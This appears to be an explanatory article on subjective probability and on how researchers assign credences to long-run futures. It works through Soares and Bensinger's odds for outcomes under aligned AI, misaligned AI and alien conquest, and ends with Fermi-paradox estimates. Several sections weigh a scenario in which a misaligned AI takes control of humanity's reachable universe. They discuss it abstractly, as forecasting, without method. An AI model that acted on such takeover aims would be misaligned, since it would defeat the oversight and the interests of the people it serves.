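# Subjective probability estimates for long-run AI and extraterrestrial futures

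## Subjective probability and the terms used to state it

A subjective probability, also called a credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. Some researchers who study the long-run future assign such numbers to outcomes such as a utopia built with the help of superintelligent AI, a universe run by an AI whose goals differ from what humans would ideally want, or a universe that aliens reach first. Because there is no record of past cases from which to estimate how often these outcomes occur, researchers base their numbers on judgement, and people disagree about whether the numbers are worth writing down.

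An AI alignment researcher, someone who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, sorted possible futures into seven grades from strong utopia to strong dystopia and assigned a probability to each grade under several scenarios. The researcher described the figures as rough and off the cuff, said they were not based on a quantitative model, and thought a few more minutes of reflection might change them. The researcher published them anyway, judging that even an unstable number gives readers more information than "likely" or "unlikely". A reader of such estimates objected that reasoning about probabilities in this field amounts to fan fiction. Which of them is right depends partly on what such a number is meant to represent.

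### Probability for an event that happens once

Many people first meet probability as a frequency. For example, a fair coin lands heads in about half of a long series of tosses. An event with only one trial, or none, has no meaningful probability on that reading. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory, thought the frequency reading failed even when there are many trials. His *On the Probability Concept* (1933) attacks the definition of probability as the limit that a frequency approaches as trials go on without end. Suppose that infant mortality in some country falls steadily towards zero. The limiting frequency of infant deaths is then zero, but mortality may stay high for years, and no insurance company could ignore it. The results of any finite number of early trials don't affect the limit, yet people only ever have a stake in a finite number of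 trials.

The same paper gives an example closer to unprecedented futures. A person budgeting for a new business relies on the conditions that seem realistic for that business, even when they differ greatly from those of every earlier firm. De Finetti considered this ordinary reasoning about probability, with past cases as one input among several. A later paper, *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (de Finetti, 1951), states more generally that a subjective probability always concerns a single trial and expresses a particular person's actual belief. On this view, one-time events need no special treatment, because every event is a single case.

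### Bets and sure losses

Degrees of belief are hard to observe, so de Finetti and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey tied them to the bets a person would accept, which are easier to observe. In the simplest version, given in the textbook chapter *Probabilism*, a person believes a proposition to degree *x* if she would pay up to £*x* for a bet that pays £1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who would pay at most 20p for a £1 bet on rain believes in rain to degree 0.2. The chapter likens this to measuring an object's mass by the number of standard kilograms that balance it.

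The rule works only if the person cares only about the money, and if a pound is worth the same to her however the bet turns out. Both conditions fail for the outcomes considered here. A person who felt sure that AI would kill everyone next year would still pay nothing for a bet that paid out on extinction, since nobody would be left to collect. Bets on which civilization ends up with a distant galaxy have no settlement date. For such questions, the price must be the hypothetical amount the person would pay if a perfectly informed referee were going to settle the bet tomorrow and money were still useful.

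Even hypothetical betting prices must be consistent with one another. A simple example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology. A person believes a statement and its denial each to degree 0.51, so she will pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on each. If a bookmaker sells her both for $1.02, exactly one pays $1, and she loses two cents whatever happens. If both her degrees of belief were 0.45, the bookmaker could buy both bets from her for 90 cents, and she would lose ten cents when one of them paid $1. A set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss is called a Dutch book.

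The full entry of the same name, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, extends the recipe to every basic rule of probability. One of those rules requires that, when two outcomes cannot both happen, the probability of getting one or the other equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Take a person who prices a $1 bet on a good future at 20 cents, one on a middling future at 30 cents, and one on "good or middling" at 40 cents. The bookmaker sells her the two separate bets for 50 cents and buys the combined bet from her for 40, which leaves her 10 cents down before anything has happened. Nothing that happens afterwards helps her:

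| Outcome | She collects | She pays out | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | $1 | $1 | 10 cents lost |
| Middling future | $1 | $1 | 10 cents lost |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | 10 cents lost |

Conversely, Lehman and Kemeny each proved in 1955 that if a person's prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee her a loss.

The threat of a sure loss is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the loss happens only if both sides place the bets and someone settles them, so an inconsistent person can avoid it by refusing to bet. A bookmaker could even take the opposite side of every bet and give her a sure gain. Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded the underlying fault as a kind of inconsistency. In the table, the woman put two different prices, 50 cents and 40 cents, on the same payoff. Her prices are inconsistent even if nobody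 bets with her, so the argument can still apply to probabilities about the far future.

The rules also require full confidence in every logical truth, including truths nobody has yet proved, which is more than people can manage. According to the encyclopedia entry, a middling confidence may fit a person's evidence better when a truth is unproved. Similarly, a person who has not yet worked out what her beliefs imply about the long-run future may change her estimate after an hour's thought, without any new evidence.

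Consistency leaves nearly everything open. One person can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and its absence at 99%, another can reverse the two figures, and no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against either. Someone with no opinion has no neutral starting point either. De Finetti rejected the idea that ignorance means spreading belief evenly over the possibilities, and compared it to treating ignorance of the temperature as a belief that it is zero degrees, which is a different temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. An even spread over seven grades of future gives the two utopian grades about 29% between them, but if the same futures are sorted into "utopia" and "everything else", an even spread gives utopia 50%.

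Some opinions are still better than others. In *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2018) insisted that "subjective" does not mean "anything goes", and that a person's probabilities should take full account of what that person knows. Doing so depends on the person's care and honesty, and correct arithmetic does not ensure it.

### Percentages, odds and log-odds

Researchers state the same belief in several notations, including odds, which give the relative weights of outcomes. A probability of 80% leaves 20% for the alternative, so the odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1 in favour. Dividing the outcome's weight by the total converts the odds back to a probability: 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Odds can cover any number of outcomes and are handy for quick estimates because the weights need not add up to 100. For example, weights of 1 : 3 : 6 mean 10%, 30% and 60%.

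Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, odds of 4 to 1 become log₂ 4 = 2, odds of 1 to 4 become −2, and even odds become 0. Adding one to the log-odds doubles the odds.

The scale is useful because a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever probability a person starts from. An observation that is four times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false multiplies the odds on the claim by four, which adds 2 to the log-odds. It takes someone at 50% to 80%, and someone at 80% to about 94%. The step from 90% to 99% (about 3.5 units) is longer on this scale than the step from 20% to 70% (about 3.2). Near zero, rounding can hide much larger differences. A table rounded to whole percentages shows 0% both for a chance of 1 in 250 and for a chance of 1 in a million, which are about 12 doublings apart.

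The same arithmetic shows how two people with consistent but opposed probabilities might come to agree. One starts at 1% and the other at 99%, and both see five independent observations, each ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:99 to roughly 1,000:1, or 99.9%, and the two nearly agree. De Finetti relied on the general fact that, under mild conditions, opinions converge as shared experience grows. There is no direct experience yet of the fate of the universe under misaligned AI. People also disagree about how strongly the indirect evidence bears on the question, so the same observations may move them by different amounts.

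### Scenarios and weighted mixtures

Many long-run estimates are conditional. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability a person gives to A supposing B happens, and it equals the probability of both together divided by the probability of B. If someone gives 30% to a misaligned AI taking control, and 6% to both a takeover and a future that still contains flourishing conscious beings, then their conditional probability of such beings given a takeover is 0.06/0.30, or 20%. A conditional probability can also be read as the price, in dollars, that the person considers fair for a bet that pays $1 if A happens and is called off, with money returned, if B does not happen. Independence is also subjective. De Finetti called A and B independent in a person's opinion when supposing B makes no difference to that person's probability for A.

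A conditional distribution gives a probability to every outcome under one scenario. To combine several into an overall distribution, multiply each by the probability of its scenario and add the results. The scenarios must not overlap, and between them they must cover everything that could happen. The researcher in the opening case did this for a humanity that never builds superintelligence, with weights of 50% for conquest by aliens, 30% for conquest by an AI that aliens had built and lost control of, and 20% for humans keeping their part of the universe. Suppose, with figures invented for the example, that the chance of a good future is 40% under the aliens, 10% under the runaway AI and 70% under the humans. The overall chance is then

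0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.37.

Swapping the weights on aliens and humans raises the total to 0.46 without changing any conditional figure. Two people can therefore agree about what each scenario would be like and still publish different totals, and a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell where they disagree.

Odds need to be converted to probabilities before they are combined across scenarios. If two equally weighted scenarios have odds of 1 to 9 and 9 to 1 on a good outcome, their probabilities are 10% and 90%, which average to 50%. Averaging the odds as ratios (1/9 and 9) gives about 4.6 to 1, or 82%, which is wrong.

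### Calibration and the Brier score

When events resolve, others can compare the stated probabilities with the results. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she states. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, because a single 70% forecast is consistent with the event either happening or not.

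Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both calibration and how well the forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 70% to an event that happens and 20% to one that does not, the squared differences are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and the score is their average, 0.065. Saying 50% both times would have scored 0.25.

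The score also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If a person believes an event has probability *p* and announces *q*, her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The score is less useful for probabilities near 0 or 1. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% receives a penalty of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% receives 0.000001. That difference is too small to notice in an ordinary average, even though one forecast is ten times the other.

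### Reports, model outputs and forecasts

A figure such as 20% can be a report of belief, the output of a model, or a forecast offered for scoring, and each is judged differently. A report is wrong if it misstates what the person believes. A model output comes from inputs and a rule. For example, someone estimates that three steps have chances of 80%, 50% and 50%, each given the steps before it, and multiplies them to get 20%. The output is wrong if an input is bad, the model leaves out a route to the outcome, or the arithmetic is wrong. A forecast is judged against what happens, which requires a question clear enough for someone to settle, a date, and enough other forecasts to show a pattern. The same person may run the model, come to believe its answer and then enter it in a tournament, but readers need to know which of these the person has done before they decide what to criticise.

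The alignment researcher's figures are reports of personal belief. They were not presented as the output of a model, so the lack of one is no objection. De Finetti held that a probability expresses one's own belief, "which cannot be unknown to oneself", but unstable estimates cast doubt on that claim. Another AI researcher who publishes such numbers has warned that the answer to the same question might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without new evidence. A person who traded at those prices would buy a £1 bet for 66p, sell it the next day for 33p, and lose 33p whatever happened. Either the belief changes that much from day to day, or it was never as exact as the number.

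Writers on the long-run future respond to this difficulty in four ways. Some publish the rough number with a warning, as the alignment researcher did. Some give no number, because they think current knowledge can't support one for an event without precedent. Others give a range, such as 10% to 40%, to express what philosophers call an imprecise credence. The rest use words like "unlikely", either in their everyday sense or as defined by an official scale that assigns each word a range of percentages.

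## Soares and Bensinger's estimates for human, AI and alien futures

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, sorted possible futures into seven grades. His probability estimates appeared in an October 2022 essay, which his colleague Rob Bensinger developed from a shorter draft by Soares and conversations between the two. Many of the essay's categories are Bensinger's.

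Soares wanted to explain how someone could hope for a future full of digital people and alien friends and still expect AI to ruin it by default, so he ranked four possible futures. He thought a friendly superintelligence would produce a far better future than unassisted humans could. Unassisted humans would plausibly do far better than a random alien species, though he found that comparison harder to judge. He expected a random alien species to do far better than the AI that humanity is likely to build with anything like current methods. Bensinger asked him to put numbers on these views.

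### Seven outcomes and four scenarios

The outcomes describe what happens to our "universe-shard", Soares's name for the part of the universe that humanity could in principle reach before hitting the cosmic horizon or the defended borders of an advanced alien civilization.

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future realizes at least 95% of its potential value. |
| Weak Utopia | The future loses more than 5% of its value, but is at least as good as a shard full of computers running glorious civilizations of merely human minds, with more satisfying lives and far fewer pointless misfortunes. |
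| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as a shard full of lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022. |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty shard, with a lot of conscious experience. |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience. An example is a shard full of tiny molecular squiggles. |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty shard, but better than Strong Dystopia. |
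| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows. |

The scale uses a percentage only for the boundary between Strong and Weak Utopia. It uses concrete scenarios to set the lower limits of Weak Utopia and Pretty Good, and defines the grades below them mostly by comparison with an empty shard. The scale therefore ranks futures without specifying how much better one is than another.

Soares gave probabilities under four scenarios. In the first, humans solve every problem of aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. In the second, humans never build superintelligence and never radically amplify their own intelligence. Soares found this so unlikely that, if it happened, he would suspect that a permanent dictatorship had banned the technology, which would lower his estimate. To rule out a dictatorship, he supposed that humanity lives in a simulation whose operators keep blocking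 the technology. In the third, a random alien species that has aligned its own superintelligence arrives tomorrow and reshapes the shard to suit its goals. In the fourth, humans deploy a superintelligence that isn't aligned with what they would ideally want.

The table gives the odds, with percentages in brackets.

| Scenario | Strong Utopia | Weak Utopia | Pretty Good | Conscious Meh | Unconscious Meh | Weak Dystopia | Strong Dystopia |
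|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | 1 (over 97%) | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
| Humans without superintelligence | 1 (3%) | 5 (15%) | 7 (21%) | 5 (15%) | 14 (42%) | 1 (3%) | ~0 |
| Aliens with aligned superintelligence | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 40 (43%) | 20 (22%) | 25 (27%) | 5 (5%) | ~0 |
| Misaligned AI | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 1 (10%) | 9 (90%) | ~0 | ~0 |

The symbol ~0 means a probability above zero but below 0.5%. Six outcomes in the top row are marked ~0, so Strong Utopia has a probability of more than 97%. The weights in the row for aliens add up to 92, so Pretty Good, with a weight of 40, has a probability of 40/92, or about 43%.

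In the table, aliens produce a future that is at least Pretty Good 46% of the time, and humans without superintelligence only 39%. This doesn't contradict the ranking, because the humans' row also counts futures in which somebody else conquers them, and those futures make up most of the row.

### Working the mixture

Soares gave odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that a humanity without superintelligence would eventually fall to an alien species or an alien-built AI. He put 50% on evolved aliens, 30% on a misaligned AI of alien origin, and the remaining 20% on humans keeping control. If humans keep control, his odds from Strong Utopia down to Weak Dystopia are 10:50:2:5:5:1. For the other two cases, he reused the odds given earlier for aliens and for misaligned AI. Whether there are aliens to meet depends on a separate argument about how early humans appeared in cosmic history.

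| What happens | Weight | Strong Utopia | Weak Utopia | Pretty Good | Conscious Meh | Unconscious Meh | Weak Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | 0.2 | 13.7% | 68.5% | 2.7% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Evolved aliens take over | 0.5 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 27.2% | 5.4% |
| Misaligned alien-built AI takes over | 0.3 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 10% | 90% | ~0 |
| Weighted total | 1 | 3% | 14% | 22% | 15% | 42% | 3% |

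For Unconscious Meh, the sum is 0.2 × 6.8% + 0.5 × 27.2% + 0.3 × 90%, or about 42%. Bensinger rounded the final odds to 1:5:7:5:14:1, so two percentages in the earlier table differ from these by one percentage point.

Almost all of the 14% for Weak Utopia comes from humans keeping control, and almost all of the 22% for Pretty Good comes from evolved aliens. Misaligned alien-built AI accounts for 27 of the 42 percentage points for Unconscious Meh. The row therefore mostly reflects Soares's views about aliens, although it is nominally about humans. His view of humans appears in the top line of the mixture, where they have an 82% chance of reaching at least Weak Utopia.

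Elsewhere in the essay, Soares guessed, with little argument, that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If the same share held among the conquerors, the 80% would split into about 53% for evolved aliens and 27% for runaway AI. Soares instead gave them 50% and 30%, which makes runaway AI 37.5% of the conquerors. Rounding to the nearest ten explains the whole difference, and using the unrounded weights would change no outcome's probability by much more than two percentage points.

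The two figures also measure different things, so they are not really inconsistent. One is a share of species, and the other is a share of the conquerors that humans might meet. If runaway AIs spread faster or further than living civilizations, humans would meet more of them than their share of species suggests. Runaway AIs would need to turn up only 1.2 times as often per species to produce his figures exactly.

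The 4 to 1 odds matter far more. One commenter thought Soares had moved too quickly from "humans lack AI" to "aliens with AI crush them". The commenter argued that humans might have hundreds of millions of years before any encounter, and that even one million would be enough to raise their own intelligence a little each generation and reach the limits of technology. Someone replied that humans would reach a limit long before then, but that it would be well below what a superintelligence could invent. The reply added that a mind able to steer any number of tiny machines at once would win a space battle against human pilots. If humans were given an even chance of keeping control, and the other two weights were reduced in proportion, the chance of at least Weak Utopia would rise from about 17% to 42%.

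Soares had not thought about the weights for long. He expected to find some of his numbers inconsistent on reflection, but did not know in which direction they would move. They could still be his best guesses at the time, since if he had known that an estimate would go up, he could have raised it already. He also invited readers to write down their own probabilities before looking at his. One reader who tried this noticed that the answers needed to be rescaled to add up to 1.

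### Misaligned AI and its rival row

The row for misaligned AI is the most lopsided of the contested rows, with 90% on a universe of more or less nothing. This is partly because of how "misaligned" is defined. In the discussion of the essay, one participant took it to cover any AI that permanently takes control and does something other than exactly what humans wanted. On that reading, an AI that happened to do what humans wanted without being steered to would count as aligned by default, so the row excludes such cases.

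The rest comes from Soares's view that consciousness is a very specific feature of how human minds work, and his doubt that an AI would need it to be powerful. The essay describes a time machine that restarts history until the universe is full of paperclips. It would push the world to an extreme result without planning or feeling anything. A commenter objected that the restarts would more likely end when something fell on the machine and broke it. That makes the machine less frightening, but it doesn't show that steering the world requires consciousness.

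Soares also warned against inferring inner life from behaviour. If people silently said "I sneezed" to themselves after every sneeze, the fact that dogs sneeze for the same ancestral reasons would be poor evidence that dogs said anything to themselves. The commenter who quoted this passage accepted the logic, but thought pain was a pretty good guess when a pig screams, and put the chance that many mammals have some inner life above 50%. Someone with that view of mammals might well also give conscious outcomes more than 10% under misaligned AI, although an AI doesn't share the mammals' ancestry.

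Soares does not think that a superintelligence being conscious would be enough to make the outcome good. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds in particular.

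A commenter who was surprised by Soares's confidence instead estimated 10% Conscious Meh, 60% Unconscious Meh and 30% Weak Dystopia. Before adjusting for other people's opinions, the commenter would have split the probability almost evenly between Unconscious Meh and Weak Dystopia. The commenter argued that developers train AI on targets that are closely related to humans but are not what humans value, such as predicting what a person will say. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what people care about once something optimizes hard for it. An AI that optimized a human-related target to the extreme might therefore fill the universe with distorted versions of human things, some of which could suffer.

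The reply was a counting argument. Among the arrangements of matter that bear some relation to what an AI learns by predicting humans, far more are unconscious than conscious. A working conscious mind is complicated, so an AI's goals would need a lot of precise detail before it wanted to build one. A superintelligence that cared only about paperclips would also be excellent at predicting humans. The argument is persuasive if goals are picked more or less blindly in training from everything related to the training target. But counting arrangements can't rule out the commenter's suspicion that training on human data favours human-like goals.

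Soares and the commenter agree that misaligned AI would be terrible compared with what humans could have had. But Soares gave less than a 1% chance in total that it would be worse than an empty universe, while the commenter gave 30%. Their odds for Weak Dystopia alone differ by a factor of more than 64. Someone who accepts the commenter's estimates could reasonably prefer human extinction without AI to a misaligned takeover, whereas on Soares's estimates the two outcomes are close to equal in value for the shard.

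One commenter on the top row could imagine humans aligning many AI systems with different owners, then deploying them so unwisely that competition led to an outcome nobody wanted. This possibility roughly halved the commenter's odds of a good outcome. Another commenter asked whether the row was true by definition, since its premise includes a machine that creates good outcomes. Someone replied that most people would agree with the row as defined, and that the remaining disagreement came largely from words such as "ideally", "good" and "problems". Soares's 97% follows almost automatically if the problems that humans have solved include deploying AI wisely, but otherwise it depends on a bold prediction about politics.

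### What "value" means

One reader began filling in probabilities but gave up, unsure whose values to use. The options included the reader's own and humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The reader complained of having to decide what is good as well as estimate how likely we are to get it. The reply was to use one's own conception of what is good. It included a prediction that extrapolating from one person's brain would give the same ultimate answers as extrapolating from everybody's. If that prediction is wrong, two people who both write 3% for Strong Utopia may be estimating the probability of different futures.

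Another commenter put Strong Utopia below 1% or above 10% depending on whether utility is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good a future can be. Suppose, for illustration, that a future with *x* solar systems of flourishing people has value *x*/(*x* + 1). The limit is then 1, and nineteen solar systems already reach 95% of it. If value instead grows in proportion to *x*, nineteen solar systems are worth almost nothing compared with the billions of galaxies that humanity might have filled.

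Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) examine this dependence in detail in *No Easy Eutopia*. They measure futures against a "best feasible" one, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. On their scale, extinction has zero value, a mostly-great future has at least 50% of the best feasible future's value, and a near-best future has at least 90%. Someone who values a future at less than half the best feasible one would rather take a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction than be guaranteed the lesser one.

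Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case, "common-sense utopia", has a hundred billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with no war and an unspoiled Earth. In an illustrative table, they give it a value of 0.0001 if value is unbounded and 0.8 if value is bounded. Its grade on Soares's scale would also depend on how value is measured. Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources would have to place it below Pretty Good, in Conscious Meh, because Pretty Good requires a whole shard of happy lives and common-sense utopia occupies one solar system. Someone who thinks value has a low upper limit could call the same world a Weak Utopia.

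A ceiling on value doesn't automatically make the target easy to hit. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if the ceiling applies to the value of the entire universe, which probably contains many other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so scale matters as much as before. The target can be easy to hit only if the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes. Even then, it is very hard to hit if good and bad things are scored on separate curves and the scores are then added. Under the illustrative formula, a universe full of flourishing scores almost 1 for its goods, but a single solar system of suffering subtracts 0.5 and brings the total below the mostly-great threshold.

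Forgiving views subtract the bad from the good, then cap the total at a low level. Moorhouse and MacAskill find them implausible. Suppose a million galaxies of good exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad. On a forgiving view, adding one common-sense utopia around one more star would raise the whole from the level of extinction to mostly great. But Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own conclusion isn't intuitively obvious either. If it is right, people should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to a guarantee of many futures that seem truly wonderful. Readers who refuse that gamble have a reason to keep a forgiving view, despite its odd implications, and to give Strong Utopia a higher probability.

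### *Better Futures* and the missing scenario

The essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill belongs to a series from the research organisation Forethought. The series introduction, *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), separates the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe such as extinction or AI takeover from the value of the future if it does. MacAskill roughly estimates the chance of survival at above 80% and the value of the future given survival at below 10% of the best feasible value. At exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

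One model behind the low second figure calculates the value of the future by multiplying independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03 and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. The average future is therefore worth roughly 6% of an exceptionally good one at the 99.9th percentile, and fewer than 2% of futures are worth at least half as much as that one.

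This can be consistent with Soares's estimate that humans with aligned superintelligence have at least a 97% chance of Strong Utopia, because his scenario supposes that humans have already solved the problem of aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an island. They argue that the island is small, while Soares's scenario assumes a perfect navigator. MacAskill also considers a future taken over by misaligned AI to have roughly zero value, which is close to Soares's judgement.

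The figures for humans who keep control don't settle anything between them either. Soares gave those humans a 68% chance of Weak Utopia, which has no fixed value, and a 14% chance of Strong Utopia. If Weak Utopia is worth 0.8 of the best future, the expected value is about 0.7. If it is worth 0.0001, the expected value is about 0.14, nearly all of it from Strong Utopia.

Soares's four scenarios leave out the case that worries MacAskill most, in which people control superintelligence and use it for mediocre ends. The commenter who feared unwise deployment described a version of this case. An overall forecast that weights only Soares's scenarios for aligned and misaligned AI will have two peaks, one near the best possible future and one near no value, because those scenarios don't cover the outcomes in between.

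Some writers reject the two-peaked shape. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls it "Dichotomy", the view that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless, and argues that none of the usual justifications for it is adequate. A short personal essay, *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value*, gives more practical reasons. Its author expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, and alignment to be relatively easy, but thinks humanity is somewhat unlikely to attempt anything as ambitious as CEV. The author therefore expects a compromise among many parties, much like the present.

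*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that the product model can't represent futures worse than extinction, because factors that run from 0 to 1 never multiply to a negative number, even though it isn't hard to imagine humanity producing such a future. Soares's scale includes these futures. He gave them a probability of about 5% if aliens take over and close to zero if a misaligned AI does.

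## What estimates about alien civilizations rest on

A forecast of a universe run by aliens depends on whether other civilizations exist near enough to matter, whether they spread before humanity does, and how good their use of the universe would be. Astronomy and geology provide some evidence about whether they exist. Estimates of how they spread come from models that use a few facts, nearly all about Earth. Researchers have only one technological species from which to generalise about what aliens would value.

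### Whether anyone else is out there

The astronomer Frank Drake proposed a simple formula for the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that humans could detect:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Here R is the number of stars that form each year, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets per star with planets. Life starts on a fraction fl of those habitable planets, a fraction fi of the living planets produce intelligence, and a fraction fc of the intelligent species become detectable. L is the number of years they stay detectable. Astronomers know the star and planet factors fairly well. Nobody knows fl, and published estimates of N run from 0.0003 to 100 million.

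The Fermi paradox is the conflict between calculations that predict many alien civilizations in our galaxy and the fact that nobody has observed one. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) attribute it to the habit of multiplying single best guesses. In their toy example, nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance that a civilization arises at a given star, and each factor is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that implies 100 civilizations on average and a chance of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ that there are none.

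Drawing each factor at random from its range, multiplying the nine, and repeating this many times gives an empty galaxy in about 21% of runs. The average is still 100 civilizations, but most of that average comes from a minority of runs in which several factors are high. The median run has only about nine civilizations, and a few low factors are enough to bring a run below one.

Sandberg and colleagues then did this with the real equation, once by multiplying published estimates picked at random for each factor, and once by using their own ranges. Their range for the rate at which life starts has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how improbable the chemistry is. They centred it on one origin of life per habitable planet, which they considered optimistic about alien life. Finally, they updated their own ranges on the fact that nobody has found aliens, which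 they formulated in different ways.

| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Own ranges, and 1,000 nearby stars show no civilization | 53% | 39% |
| Own ranges, and no surveyed galaxy has a civilization using most of its starlight | 66% | 54% |
| Own ranges, and nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

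Listening to nearby stars hardly changes the estimates. The figures in the last row are so high because they rest on the assumption that a civilization, once it exists, would probably have spread across the galaxy by now. For a reader who doubts that, figures nearer the middle of the table are more suitable. The rest of the result comes mostly from the huge range for the origin of life. Even with every other factor at the most optimistic published value, Sandberg and colleagues got a 41% chance that there are no other civilizations in the galaxy.

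The one piece of evidence about how likely life is to begin is that it started early on Earth. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if intelligence usually takes about four billion years to evolve, only planets where life started early produce observers. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, found that the estimate depended mainly on prior assumptions about the origin of life.

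The astronomer David Kipping avoided part of this difficulty by comparing two extreme hypotheses, that life starts quickly on a planet like the early Earth and that it starts slowly. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping 2020) calculates how much better a quick start fits the dates when life and intelligence appeared on Earth. Life and intelligence both have to appear within the roughly 5.3 billion years for which Earth can support creatures like us. If both are slow, every pair of dates that fits in this window is about equally likely, and life appears within the first 0.3 billion years in only about 11% of cases. If life starts quickly, it always appears that early, so the dates favour a quick start by 8.7 to 1. This figure relies on disputed chemical traces of life from 4.1 billion years ago, and with undisputed microfossils the odds are only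 about 3 to 1. Both figures are minimums, because the odds rise if intelligence is not so slow to develop.

In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) raised the odds favoring a quick start to life over a slow one to 13 to 1, using a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. Someone who began by thinking quick and slow equally likely would end at about 93% for quick, while someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against quick would still be at 77 to 1 against. Sandberg and colleagues put half their weight on life starting less than once per habitable planet. Applying odds of 13 to 1 to their ranges would cut that half to roughly 7% and remove most of the 52% chance of an empty galaxy. But this holds only if planets like the early Earth are common, and Kipping warns that they could be incredibly rare.

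The dates of events in Earth's history provide almost no evidence about how readily intelligence evolves. Kipping's 2020 analysis gives odds of 3 to 2 that intelligent observers would rarely evolve again if Earth's history started over, which is a shift from 50% to 60%.

Astrobiologists are more hopeful than these numbers might suggest, although it is hard to know by how much. In *Surveys of the Scientific Community on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Life*, published in *Nature Astronomy*, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues (2025) asked researchers how far they agreed that alien life is likely to exist. They did not ask for probabilities, so a researcher who put the chance at 60% and one who put it at 99.99% could both have answered "agree". Among astrobiologists, 86.6% agreed or strongly agreed that basic life is likely to exist somewhere in the universe, 67.4% that complex life is, and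 58.2% that intelligent life is.

Vickers, the philosopher of science who led the survey, makes much the same point in *Do aliens exist?*. He imagines 100 billion billion habitable worlds and a pessimist who gives life one chance in a billion billion on each. The pessimist would still expect about 100 living worlds, and so should agree that alien life exists. The question also covered the whole universe, most of which humanity could never reach. Only 10.2% of astrobiologists disagreed that intelligent aliens exist, but nearly a third were neutral, compared with 12% for basic life. Leaving out the neutral votes raises agreement about intelligent life to 85%, so it matters a good deal whether a neutral vote means "about even" or "I'd rather not guess".

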